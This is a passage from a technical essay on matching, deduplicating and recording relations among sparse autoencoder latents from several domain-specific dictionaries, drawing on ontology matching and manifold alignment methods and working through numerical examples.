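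| Nearest neighbour: latents with co-activation of at least 0.7 | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Nearest neighbour: latents with decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Transport cost with equal weights, ε = 0.30 | 1.264 | 1.265 |
| Transport cost with energy weights, ε = 0.30 | 1.028 | 1.054 |

With equal weights, the difference between topics nearly disappears. For dictionaries of equal size, transport with equal weights and no blurring gives the same result as one-to-one assignment. Much of the method's ability to represent splits therefore comes from the energy weights. Suvorikova and colleagues attribute 64% of the difference between topics to changes in how energy is distributed over the latents, and the rest to changes in which latents fire together.

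The third row is surprising because its dictionaries have almost nothing in common when matched by decoder cosine, but share about 30% of their latents when matched by co-activation. However, each dictionary has only 64 latents for a 64-dimensional activation, far fewer than the wide dictionaries an audit would use.

Suvorikova and colleagues also trained dictionaries with 3,072 and 6,144 latents for three larger models and ranked the latents by energy on neutral text. The strongest latents, which together held half the energy, accounted for 16 to 29% of the transport cost, while the weakest, which held the last 10%, accounted for 28 to 40%. Energy on the two test topics may differ from energy on neutral text, which could explain part of the weakest latents' large share. Still, the rarely active latents that motivate domain dictionaries seem to be especially hard to match. Confidence intervals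 are also least reliable for such latents, because the intervals can be far too narrow when a few rare documents strongly affect the estimate.

### Does an unmatched latent add anything?

A latent without a match may contain new information or repeat what several latents in the other dictionary already cover. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error, a procedure they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope, with 16,384 and 32,768.

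The arithmetic explains why the test works. Let r be the smaller dictionary's residual on some token. Adding a latent with strength f and a direction d of length 1 changes the squared error to

$$\|r - f d\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2f\,(r\cdot d) + f^2$$

The error falls only if r · d is greater than f/2, meaning the smaller dictionary was missing more than half of what the latent adds. If it was missing less, adding the latent overshoots.

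Leask and colleagues call latents that reduce the error *novel latents* and those that repeat existing information *reconstruction latents*. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by their highest decoder cosine with any latent in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and latents above 0.7 tended to increase it. A simple case gives almost the same threshold. Suppose the closest existing latent has cosine c with the new one and already covers as much of its contribution as a single latent can. The part still missing along d is then f(1 − c²), which is more than f/2 only if c is below 0.71. But the threshold for the Gemma dictionaries was 0.4, perhaps because several existing latents together covered what no single one did. An inspector should therefore measure the change in error on domain text, at least for latents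 that matter to the audit, rather than borrow a threshold from another model.

Leask and colleagues compared a 1,536-latent dictionary with a 768-latent one and found that 657 of the larger dictionary's latents (43%) had no counterpart in the smaller one with a cosine similarity above 0.7. One of these latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts have a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where it fired, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Between dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7, so random variation in training probably explains only a small part of the 43%.

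Adding reconstruction latents requires removing the latents they duplicate. Leask and colleagues linked every pair above the threshold and treated each connected group as a unit. If one latent in the smaller dictionary was linked to three in the larger, they replaced the one with the three. They first added the novel latents, which raised the number of latents firing per token, and then swapped the connected groups, which usually lowered it. This took them step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. Reconstruction improved on average during both stages, although they note that individual swaps generally increased the error.

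The connected groups also included some latents in the larger dictionary that were close to several latents in the smaller one, which splitting can't explain. A "blue square" latent, for example, would be close to both "blue" and "square". To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary instead of the model's activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and described each direction using about four of them. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

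The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving 45% unexplained. In another test, a language model was given descriptions of a latent's parts and had to pick out that latent's description from five options. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but the four wrong options described random latents and may often have been easy to rule out. Some of the parts look more like associations than components. For example, the latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These results don't establish that the model itself combines these parts to represent Einstein or Android.

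There is stronger evidence that the parts closely resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Large and small dictionaries therefore seem to describe some of the same information at different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a canonical list, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible units, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet, but a canonical list would be hard to reconcile with their findings. If one dictionary has a feature for Einstein and another has features for scientists, fame and Germany, deleting duplicates won't turn them into a single list of basic features.

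### Matching across layers

An inventory of a whole model also has to join dictionaries from different layers, or a feature that persists through several layers could be counted again at each one. Decoder cosine is less reliable between layers, as discussed earlier, and *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) warns that the residual stream's organisation may change with depth.

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched latents between Gemma Scope dictionaries one to one, using only the dictionaries' weights. Each latent fires only above a learned threshold, and the thresholds tend to rise through the layers as activations grow. Before matching, Balagansky and colleagues multiplied each latent's direction by its threshold and divided its encoder weights by the same number. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but puts the difference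 in scale into the directions, so the matching can account for it.

A language model then compared descriptions of the matched latents. It rated almost none as having the same meaning in the earliest layers, but more after layer 10. For matches that started at layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. Chaining matches between neighbouring layers worked over short distances, but the matches drifted over longer ones. The failure in early layers may come partly from the dictionaries, whose sparsity varies widely there. Choosing dictionaries with similar sparsity improved reconstruction.

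Balagansky and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time, using matched latents to predict the next layer's activation. After layer 10, this did little harm to the model's predictions. But reusing the previous layer's reconstruction without matching worked about as well, so the test may mainly show that activations change little from one layer to the next.

Paulo and Belrose suspect that the matches depend on the seed that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries share. Balagansky and colleagues found that pairing latents by position, such as latent 500 at one layer with latent 500 at the next, gave large errors. This is some evidence that the shared seed did not keep corresponding latents in the same positions. The seed could still have made their directions more alike, and only repeating the experiment with a different seed at each layer would settle the question.

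*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares latents by the contexts in which they fire. For each latent, the method takes the 500 tokens on which that latent fires most strongly and looks up the model's activations on those tokens at one common layer. The distance between two latents is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of activations into the other. This is also optimal transport, but within a pair of latents. The method then matches each latent to its nearest neighbour, so unlike Suvorikova's, it doesn't divide a latent among several counterparts.

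A language model judged whether the descriptions of matched latents were similar, using a sample of 100 latents per setting. The table also includes a simpler version that compares only each set's average activation, and the nearest-neighbour rule from *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), which is based on decoder cosine similarity.

| Layers matched | Transport between contexts | Average of contexts | Decoder cosine |
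| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23% | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17% | 20% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 59% | 55% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 34% | 40% | 10% |

With 100 latents, differences of a few percentage points could easily be chance. The large gains are all for Gemma, where the dictionaries describe the output of each layer's feedforward block. The GPT-2 dictionaries describe the residual stream, which carries directions from one layer to the next. This probably explains why decoder cosine does so much better for neighbouring layers in GPT-2. Since the average of the contexts does about as well as the full transport calculation, most of the benefit seems to come from comparing latents on the same tokens at a common layer. The evaluation also relies on short descriptions, which can agree even when the latents differ.

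Even a perfect pairwise method would miss cases where a latent before a layer and a latent in the layer's update together lead to one after it. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) looks for these cases using three dictionaries per layer, one each for the residual stream before the layer, the update from its feedforward block, and the residual stream afterwards. If the first two latents have directions at right angles and contribute equally, the third may point along their sum and have a cosine of 0.71 with each. A nearest-neighbour rule would then match the third latent to only one of them and record that feature as having persisted, when the layer had combined two features into a new one.

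## Recording relations and removing duplicates across many dictionaries

An inspector who has matched a medical dictionary with a legal one may want to add dictionaries for insurance, chemistry and a dozen other domains. Each new dictionary adds duplicates, splits and latents with no counterpart, and the inspector needs a consistent way to record these before removing anything. People who maintain medical terminologies have a similar problem, because different institutions have built separate lists of diseases, drugs and body parts. Ontology matching, the field that joins such lists, has a standard way to record how two entries relate.

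### How ontology matching works

An ontology is a vocabulary that a computer can reason with. It lists classes such as "lung" and "epithelium", gives each one a name and often some synonyms, and adds axioms, which are logical rules such as "every lung is an organ" or "nothing is both a disease and a temperature". Matching two ontologies produces an alignment, which is a set of correspondences. Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, write a correspondence as

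$$\langle e_1,\, e_2,\, r,\, c \rangle$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are entities from the two ontologies, r is the relation between them, and c is a confidence, usually between 0 and 1. The relation is typically "equivalent", "narrower" or "broader". Some matchers also use "overlapping" and "disjoint" (nothing belongs to both classes). One correspondence in the paper marks "alveolus epithelium" in an ontology of mouse anatomy as "equivalent" to "Alveolar_Epithelium" in one of human anatomy.

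Those two ontologies are a standard test for matchers. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest full round of a yearly comparison, the OAEI, in which 20 systems took part. The mouse ontology has 2,744 classes and the human one 3,304, which makes about 9 million possible pairs, but the reference alignment, which experts checked by hand, contains only about 1,500. Matchers therefore begin with candidate selection, a quick search that discards most pairs, for example those whose names have no word in common.

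They then score the remaining candidates using up to three kinds of evidence. Lexical matching compares names and synonyms. It usually starts by simplifying the text, which can create false matches. *How Does A Text Preprocessing Pipeline Affect Syntactic Ontology Matching?* (2024) proposes using a language model to remove these afterwards. Structural matching compares an entity's neighbours, assuming that equivalent classes tend to have equivalent parents and children. Instance-based matching compares the things that belong to each class. If two libraries file mostly the same books under "cardiology" and "heart medicine", the headings probably correspond, even if their names differ.

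The last step is repair, in which a program searches for contradictions created by the alignment and removes one of the correspondences responsible for each, preferably the one with the lowest confidence. For example, suppose one ontology lists "cold" as a disease and has an axiom that nothing is both a disease and a temperature, while another lists "cold" as a temperature. If the alignment equates the two "cold" classes and the two "temperature" classes, then a cold is both a disease and a temperature, so no cold can exist.

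### What current matchers can do

| System (OAEI 2025, mouse and human anatomy) | Precision | Recall | F-score | Free of contradictions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | No |
| Agent-OM | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 | No |
| LogMapLLM | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 | Yes |
| LogMapBio | 0.885 | 0.911 | 0.898 | Yes |
| LogMap | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.881 | Yes |
| Identical names only | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 | No |

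Precision is the share of a system's correspondences that appear in the reference alignment, recall is the share of the reference alignment that the system found, and the F-score is their harmonic mean. These are good scores, but much of the reference alignment is easy to find, since pairing classes with identical names finds 62% of it with almost no errors. Among the pairs whose names differ, Matcha found 82% and LogMap 60%. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues also note that established methods have plateaued on long-running tests like this one.

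Repair seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In a test on ontologies about organising conferences, LogMap had an F-score of 0.64 and no consistency violations. The top system, ALIN, scored 0.65 but had 107 violations.

Several of the newer systems use language models. Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025), in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, entered a matcher built from language-model agents, which came second on anatomy. Lushnei and colleagues used a language model only to judge the correspondences LogMap was uncertain about. On anatomy, LogMap by itself accepted all 259 of these, of which 165 were right and 94 wrong. The best language model they tried accepted 95% of the right ones and rejected 74% of the wrong ones. Over nine tasks these figures averaged 82% and 73%, but the average F-score of the whole alignment rose only from 0.737 to 0.749, partly because the language model did not judge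 most of the correspondences.

A third ontology can be a better source of extra evidence for a match than a language model. Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues (2025), in *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025*, report that LogMapBio ranked first on average in the biomedical track, ahead of the version that uses a language model. LogMapBio uses mediating ontologies, so it can connect two classes with different names if both match the same class in a third ontology. On one pair of disease ontologies, this gave a recall of 0.61, compared with 0.48 for the language-model version.

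*Open Ontologies* (2026) found that the rule for choosing among candidates can matter more than how the matcher weights its signals. Requiring a stable one-to-one matching, in which no two entities would both score higher with each other than with their assigned partners, raised the F-score on anatomy from 0.182 to 0.832. Adjusting the signal weights changed the score by less than 0.004, although most structural signals were zero on this task, so reweighting could have little effect. The one-to-one rule works for anatomy because each ontology normally has one class for a structure such as the lung, but it is less suitable for latents, where one often corresponds to several others.

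Two other OAEI tests are closer to the problem with latents, and the results were poor. In one, systems had to find relations other than equivalence between product catalogues. The reference alignment for one pair of catalogues has 329 equivalences and 55,573 overlaps. The best average F-score across the five pairs was 9%. A more lenient score replaces each class with the set of classes below it and gives credit for partial overlap, but the best result was still only 13%. Language models don't yet solve this problem. *LLM Driven Justified Ontology Alignment* (2026) finds that they propose good candidates when names are similar, but are weaker at choosing the relation and using the ontology's structure.

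In the other test, the entities had no names. Each one linked a drug, a genetic factor and an effect on the patient, and the matching systems had to compare entities by these links. No system succeeded. LogMap matched none of these entities until the organisers gave them names, and changing the links then had no effect on its matches. Matcha could match two unnamed entities but ran out of memory on the full task. Latents also have no names, so the high scores on anatomy don't show how well the same systems would match latents.

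### Applying the steps to latents

The pipeline itself carries over better than the software does.

| Step | For ontologies | For latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate selection | Shared words in names | High decoder cosine, or firing on some of the same tokens |
| Lexical matching | Names and synonyms | Written explanations |
| Structural matching | Parents and children | Relations to other latents in the same dictionary |
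| Instance-based matching | Shared members | Co-activation on the shared evaluation corpus |
| Repair | Contradictions with axioms | Conflicts among the matches themselves |

Candidate selection should use both of the tests in the table, because either can miss a pair that the other finds. Instance-based matching is the most useful of the three kinds of evidence, because the tokens on which a latent fires are like the members of a class. They can also show which relation holds. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of tokens in the corpus on which latents A and B fire, the share of A's tokens on which B also fires is

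$$s(A \to B) = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{|T_A|}$$

Suppose that a latent for negated symptoms fires on 500 tokens, a general negation latent fires on 1,000, and both fire on 480 of the same tokens. The general latent fires on 96% of the symptom latent's tokens, but the symptom latent fires on only 48% of the general latent's. The inspector would therefore record "negated symptoms" as narrower than "negation". If both shares are close to 100%, the latents are candidates for equivalence, subject to the tests of direction and strength described earlier. If both shares are moderate, the latents overlap.

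The shares need to be compared with what chance would produce. A latent that fires on 60% of all tokens will cover about 60% of any unrelated latent's tokens. Rare latents can be recorded as "disjoint" too readily. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 100 of the same million tokens would share 0.01 tokens on average, so finding none in common is no evidence about their relation.

Absorption causes a more serious error. In the earlier example, the latent for "short" should count as narrower than the one for words starting with S, but the two look disjoint by the token test. Only their similar directions suggest a mistake, so an inspector should recheck any pair with similar directions and few shared tokens before recording a relation.

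The repair step is much less effective for dictionaries because they have no axioms. No rule forbids a latent for diseases and a latent for temperatures from firing on the same token, so a program has no contradiction to search for. Inspectors could write their own rules, for example that a latent for English text and a latent for Russian text should rarely fire together. But each rule would be a guess about the model, and a violation might mean that the guess was wrong.

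There is also no reference alignment for latents, so nobody can calculate the precision or recall of a merge. An inspector can test a procedure on planted duplicates by copying a dictionary, splitting a few hundred latents in the copy by hand and checking whether the procedure reunites them. Planted splits are probably tidier than real ones, so this test gives a best case. The OAEI (2026) campaign has a new track on defence and security vocabularies that gives the matcher a fixed pool of candidates for each entity and lets it reject all of them. A judge of latents needs that option too, because many latents in a domain dictionary have no counterpart.

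Finally, a human expert usually chose each class's name, whereas a language model wrote each latent's explanation. Lushnei and colleagues' judge could also draw on what it had learned about lungs and tumours from its training text. For latents, it would have little besides the explanations, which are often too coarse to separate different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) show that merging by words does work for browsing a large collection of texts. They learn which words go with each latent, average numerical representations of those words, and group the latents into as many topics as the user wants. In an audit, this method would probably group latents for aspirin and ibuprofen together, because it is meant to collect related latents rather than find duplicates.

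### Checking latents against an existing ontology

An existing ontology can give some latents more reliable names. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of the image model DINOv2 and compared the latents with WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Their images belonged to 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog, and each class had a place in that hierarchy.

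For latent k, let $C_k$ be the set of classes on which it fires, and let $h_k$ be the narrowest WordNet concept that includes them all. If $L(h_k)$ is the full set of classes under that concept, the latent's ontological coverage is

$$\frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|}$$

If a collection has only two whale classes, a latent that fires on both and nothing else has a coverage of 1. If it also fires on submarines, the narrowest concept that includes all three classes may be as broad as "object". If 900 classes fall under that concept, coverage drops to 3/900, or about 0.003. A single stray class can therefore give an otherwise coherent latent a very low score. A latent that fires on only one class automatically gets a perfect score, so Olson and colleagues also report the average number of levels between the classes and their narrowest shared concept.

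Of 491,520 latents across all 40 layers, 479 had a coverage above 0.99. Only 6 of 491,520 random directions did, and none of the model's 61,440 original coordinates did. In one late layer, 90 latents fired on several classes and had perfect coverage, including latents for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. The comparison with random directions is strong evidence that some latents follow the hierarchy. But these 479 are about 0.1% of all latents, and many latents in the early layers hardly fired.

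A medical terminology might serve the same purpose for a medical dictionary. If two latents each fit an entry in the terminology, the inspector could record the relation that the terminology gives between those entries. But the terminology could not serve as a reference alignment for the whole dictionary, because a latent that fits no entry may still capture something the model uses.

### Why matches do not chain

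With three or more dictionaries, chaining matches saves work but can pair latents that represent different features. If latent A matches B and B matches C, A and C are guaranteed to be the same feature only if the matches are exact. Latents match only approximately, so the errors can add up.

The cosine c between two directions corresponds to an angle θ, with c = cos θ. If A is at an angle θ from B, and C is at the same angle from B on the opposite side, A and C are 2θ apart. The lowest possible cosine between A and C is therefore

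$$\cos 2\theta = 2c^2 - 1$$

At the usual threshold of 0.7, the cosine between A and C can be as low as −0.02, so they may be at right angles even though each matches B. At 0.9, the minimum is 0.62. To guarantee a cosine of at least 0.7 between A and C, both links need a cosine of at least 0.92. The possible angle grows with each link. At 0.96, the strict limit from the earlier experiments on vision models, each link can span about 16°, so the ends of a six-link chain can be more than 90° apart.

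This is the worst case. If A and C differ from B in unrelated ways, their cosine is about c², which is 0.49 for c = 0.7 and 0.81 for c = 0.9. The mixed negation latents in the earlier example fit this pattern. The medical and legal latents each have a cosine of 0.89 with pure negation and 0.8 with each other.

Co-activation isn't transitive either. Suppose a general negation latent in an insurance dictionary fires equally often on symptoms and on obligations, a medical latent covers only the symptoms, and a legal latent covers only the obligations. If all three fire with the same strength, the medical and legal latents each have a co-activation of 0.71 with the general latent but 0 with each other.

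Even "narrower than" isn't transitive when it holds only approximately. Suppose latent A fires on 10 tokens, latent B fires on 100, and 9 tokens are shared. Suppose also that latent C fires on 90 of B's tokens. At a threshold of 90%, A is narrower than B and B is narrower than C. But the 9 tokens that A shares with B may all be among the 10 of B's tokens on which C doesn't fire, so A and C may have no tokens in common.

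### Grouping latents from three domains

The choice of grouping method decides how much damage these failures do. Take four latents from three dictionaries. The medical dictionary has one for absence ("denies chest pain") and one for prohibition ("do not take with alcohol"). The insurance dictionary has a single latent for negation, and the legal dictionary has one for prohibition ("the tenant shall not"). To keep the arithmetic simple, let their directions lie in one plane, at 0°, 90°, 34° and 70°, respectively. The decoder cosines are then:

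| | Insurance: negation | Law: prohibition | Medicine: prohibition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine: absence | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Insurance: negation | | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Law: prohibition | | | 0.94 |

**Greedy removal** goes through the latents one at a time and keeps a latent only if its cosine with every latent kept so far is below a threshold. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses this rule, with a threshold of 0.7, to pool latents from many training runs, taking the runs in order. Here the result depends on the order of the dictionaries. Starting with medicine keeps the two medical latents and drops the others. Starting with law, then insurance, keeps legal prohibition and medical absence. Starting with insurance, then law, keeps insurance negation and medical prohibition. The order may not matter much when runs differ only by seed, but with domain dictionaries it determines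 which domain's version of a feature is kept. Every dropped latent is close to some kept latent, but two latents dropped because of the same kept latent may be at right angles to each other.

Grouping latents by **connected components**, as Leask and colleagues did for their swaps, means counting all latents joined by a chain of matches as one feature. The pairs at 0.83, 0.81 and 0.94 form a chain, so all four latents end up in one group, including the medical dictionary's absence and prohibition latents, which are at right angles to each other.

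**Complete-link clustering** merges two groups only if the similarity between every latent in one and every latent in the other exceeds the threshold, starting with the closest pair. It joins the two prohibition latents at 0.94, then medical absence and insurance negation at 0.83, and stops because some pairs between these two groups fall below 0.7. This is the most sensible result of the three, though it doesn't show that the insurance latent is nearly as close to legal prohibition.

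**A cycle-consistency check** looks for conflicts among matches instead of grouping features. The inspector follows the best match from one dictionary to the next until the path returns to the first dictionary. Here, medical absence matches insurance negation, which matches legal prohibition, which matches medical prohibition. The path doesn't return to the feature it started from, so at least one of the matches can't be an equivalence. Removing the weakest match, at 0.81, gives the same two groups as complete-link clustering.

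A cycle may also fail because of a split. If insurance and law each have one general negation latent and medicine has three narrow ones, a cycle that starts at the medical latent for negated treatments may end at the one for negated symptoms. The inspector should record the medical latents as narrower than the general ones and doesn't need to remove any links. A cycle that closes is weaker evidence if the dictionaries share a base.

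In this example I would not merge the insurance latent with anything. Its cosine of 0.83 with medical absence gives a layer error of at least 0.31, even at the best ratio of strengths, and the limit used earlier was 0.25. It would be more accurate to record that the latent "overlaps with medical absence and with legal prohibition". The two prohibition latents could meet the limit, but if they are equally strong, they would also need a co-activation of at least 0.93.

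### From three dictionaries to twenty

Twenty dictionaries form 190 pairs. With 16,384 latents in each dictionary, every pair requires 16,384², or about 268 million, cosines, which makes 51 billion in total. For activations with 2,500 coordinates, this takes about 255 trillion multiplications and additions, which a processor that performs 100 trillion a second would finish in about three seconds.

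Judging the matches is a much greater burden. If each latent in the first dictionary of a pair has one candidate partner in the second, there are about 3.1 million candidates. A person who spent a minute on each would need 26 years of full-time work. At the prices that Lushnei and colleagues list for their best model, the same number of short questions would cost only about $60 to $100, but accuracy would be an obstacle. If half the candidates were wrong and the model did as well as it did on uncertain pairs of medical terms, it would accept about 420,000 wrong matches and reject about 280,000 right ones. It would probably do worse on latents, for the reasons given above.

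The OAEI has measured the effect of such errors in tests with simulated users. On anatomy, ALIN had an F-score of 0.913 without help and 0.932 with a user who always answered correctly. With a user who was wrong 10% of the time, it scored 0.909, slightly worse than without help. LogMap, which uses answers only to filter its candidates, was less affected by errors. Its score rose from 0.880 without help to 0.912 with perfect answers, and was 0.881 when 20% of the answers were wrong.

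The weaknesses of the grouping methods also get worse with more dictionaries. Suppose the 20 dictionaries contain 50,000 distinct features and a million matches pass the threshold, of which 3% are wrong. If those 30,000 wrong links fall at random, random graph theory predicts that grouping by connected components would put nearly a third of all the features into a single group.

Complete-link clustering can instead split a feature that many dictionaries share, because it requires every pair of latents in a group to pass the matching test. A feature that appears in all 20 dictionaries has 190 pairs. If each pair had an independent 95% chance of passing, all of them would pass only about 6 times in 100,000. Real pairs aren't independent, so the true figure would be higher, but the requirement still needs to be relaxed. One option is to require each latent to have a cosine of at least 0.96 with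 the average direction of its group, which guarantees that any two latents in the group have a cosine of at least 0.84 with each other.

Matching every dictionary to a common hub, such as the base dictionary, would reduce the 190 comparisons to 20. LogMapBio uses mediating ontologies this way, and its results suggest that matching through a hub can find pairs that direct comparison misses. But a match through a hub depends on two links, so guaranteeing a cosine of 0.96 between two domain latents would require each to have a cosine of 0.99 with the hub latent. The hub also can't connect latents for features that the base dictionary lacks, and domain dictionaries are meant to capture those features. It seems best to use the hub for common features such as punctuation and grammar, and to compare the remaining latents directly.

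People should then concentrate on uncertain matches that affect the audit, such as a possible merge of two latents related to deception, and on a random sample of the automatic merges. If 20 merges in a sample of 400 are wrong, the error rate is probably between 3% and 7%. Rarely active latents need a separate sample, because they are harder to match and a small general sample would include few of them.

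### A record for each merged feature

Some merges will be wrong whatever the method, so the inspector needs a record of each merge to be able to undo it. The example record below uses invented values for the two prohibition latents.

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Members | Legal dictionary, latent 812; medical dictionary, latent 4,077 |
| Origin | Model version, layer, and a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) for each dictionary |
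| Relation | Equivalent |
| Similarity | Decoder cosine 0.94; co-activation 0.95; strength ratio 1.0; layer error 0.21 |
| Shared tokens | 93% of the legal latent's; 91% of the medical latent's |
| Corpus | 200 medical negligence judgments, version 2 |
| Procedure | Complete-link clustering; minimum cosine 0.9; version of the code |
| What was kept | The legal latent's direction and firing rule |
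| Judgment | One language model, then one person; confidence 0.8 |
| Open conflicts | Insurance negation overlaps with the legal latent (cosine 0.81); cycle check failed |

The confidence needs a note on how the inspector arrived at it, because matchers don't use a common scale. In an OAEI test on ontologies about recycling and reuse, every correspondence to which Matcha gave its highest confidence was wrong, while correct ones had scores as low as 0.93. A confidence is easier to interpret if it is a measured frequency, such as the share of similar merges that people approved in a random sample.

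The records should also be in a fixed format that a program can read. *Improving LLM-based Ontology Matching with fine-tuning on synthetic data* (2025) describes an early experiment in which a language model received two whole ontologies and wrote its alignment in ordinary prose, which made automatic evaluation impossible. Ontology matching has a suitable table format for sharing correspondences, SSSOM, which the OAEI's software accepts. An inspector could use it for latents by adding columns for the similarity scores and the corpus.

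Narrower, broader and overlapping pairs also need records, even though they aren't merged. Otherwise, the next person to compare the dictionaries would have to find and judge the same near-duplicates again. Latents with no match should have an entry listing the dictionaries searched, since a match may turn up when someone adds another domain.

The original dictionaries should stay on disk unchanged. At two bytes per number, the encoder weights and decoder directions of all 20 dictionaries take up only about 3.3 gigabytes, so there is little reason to delete anything. Suppose a later test shows that removing the medical prohibition latent changes the model's answers about drug interactions, but removing the legal one doesn't. The inspector can then look up the merge, restore latent 4,077 from the medical dictionary and repeat only the parts of the audit that used the merged feature.

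## When partial descriptions determine a single whole

Even a carefully recorded merge may produce only one of many dictionaries that fit the domain dictionaries equally well. Manifold learning, which recovers curved surfaces from scattered data points, has a similar problem. Its methods fit a flat model to each small neighbourhood and then join these models, and mathematicians have worked out when they can be joined in only one way.

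### Joining local models

In *Global Coordination of Local Linear Models*, Roweis, Saul and Hinton described images of faces with 64 local models, each with its own coordinates. Rotating a model's coordinates and adjusting its weights to compensate doesn't change how well it fits, so ordinary training leaves each model with an arbitrary orientation. To prevent this, they added a training term that penalises differences between the positions that two models assign to an image in both their neighbourhoods. Brand (2003), in *Charting a manifold*, joined the local models after fitting them, weighting each data point by the product of its probabilities under the two models being joined. A point that belongs to only one of them therefore has no influence on how they join.

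Zhang and Zha's method in *Principal Manifolds and Nonlinear Dimension Reduction via Local Tangent Space Alignment* is the easiest to follow step by step. The aim is to give each point $j$ a global coordinate $\tau_j$, such as its distance along a curve.

1. For each point, take its nearest neighbours and fit a flat piece through them (a line, if the data lie on a curve). Record the position of each neighbour j on piece i as a local coordinate $\theta_j^{(i)}$.
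2. Allow each piece its own shift $c_i$ and linear map $L_i$, and choose these together with the global coordinates to minimise

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in i} \big\|\tau_j - c_i - L_i\,\theta_j^{(i)}\big\|^2$$

3. Rule out the useless solution that puts every point in the same place. The best shifts and maps can be worked out from the global coordinates, so the whole sum reduces to one matrix, called the alignment matrix. Its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, after the constant one, give the global coordinates.

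A road has points P, Q, R and S, and two pieces each describe part of it. The first piece puts P, Q and R at −1, 0 and 1. The second runs the other way and puts Q, R and S at 1, 0 and −1. The shared points, Q and R, line up only if the second piece is flipped and then shifted by 1, which puts S at 2. If the pieces shared only R, the second could continue past R or fold back over the first, and it could be stretched by any amount, all with zero error.

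Zha and Zhang, in *Spectral Properties of the Alignment Matrices in Manifold Learning*, show this failure on 100 points along a spiral, divided into 19 sections. When neighbouring sections shared two points, the method recovered distance along the spiral. After they deleted one point from each of two sections, two of the joins had only one shared point, and the result no longer followed the spiral. The data were free of noise, so the missing overlap alone caused the failure. Joining two d-dimensional pieces requires d + 1 shared points that don't all lie in a flat subspace of fewer dimensions. More overlap also makes the join more stable, because the gap between the alignment matrix's zero eigenvalues and the next one grows with the square of the overlap, and a larger gap lets the method tolerate larger errors in the local pieces.

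With many pieces, it is harder to tell whether the solution is unique. *Global registration of multiple point clouds using semidefinite programming* (2013) calls a collection of pieces "affinely rigid" if it fixes all the points up to one affine transformation of the whole. *Non-degenerate Rigid Alignment in a Patch Framework* (2023) gives a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a unique alignment. It conjectures that the necessary condition is also sufficient, but checking that condition would take exponential time.

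### What carries over to dictionaries

Two dictionaries for the same layer of a model describe the same activation vectors in the same coordinates. There is no unknown rotation between them, so an inspector can compare a medical latent's direction with a legal one's directly, without this kind of alignment.

Roweis and colleagues warn that noise can leave a local model at right angles to the surface it should describe, and that joining the models afterwards can't repair this. Likewise, matching can't repair a domain dictionary whose latents are badly formed.

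Two things remain undetermined. Dictionaries can use different directions within the same subspace, as seems to happen with unstable latents in practice. And no domain dictionary provides evidence about inputs outside every domain.

A circular feature shows both problems. *From Flat to Hierarchical* notes that researchers have found multidimensional features for concepts such as the days of the week. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, with each hour spanning 15°. The times in clinic notes run from 08:00 to 16:00, and those in a security firm's night logs run from 20:00 to 04:00.

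The clinic dictionary could describe its arc with two latents, one pointing towards 08:00 and one towards 16:00. Noon is then the sum of the two, each at strength 1. The security dictionary could likewise have latents for 20:00 and 04:00. All four directions lie in one plane, but no clinic latent has a cosine above 0.5 with a security latent, so an inspector using the usual threshold of 0.7 would list four unrelated features. The inspector could find the shared plane by comparing the subspace spanned by the clinic pair with the one spanned by the security pair.

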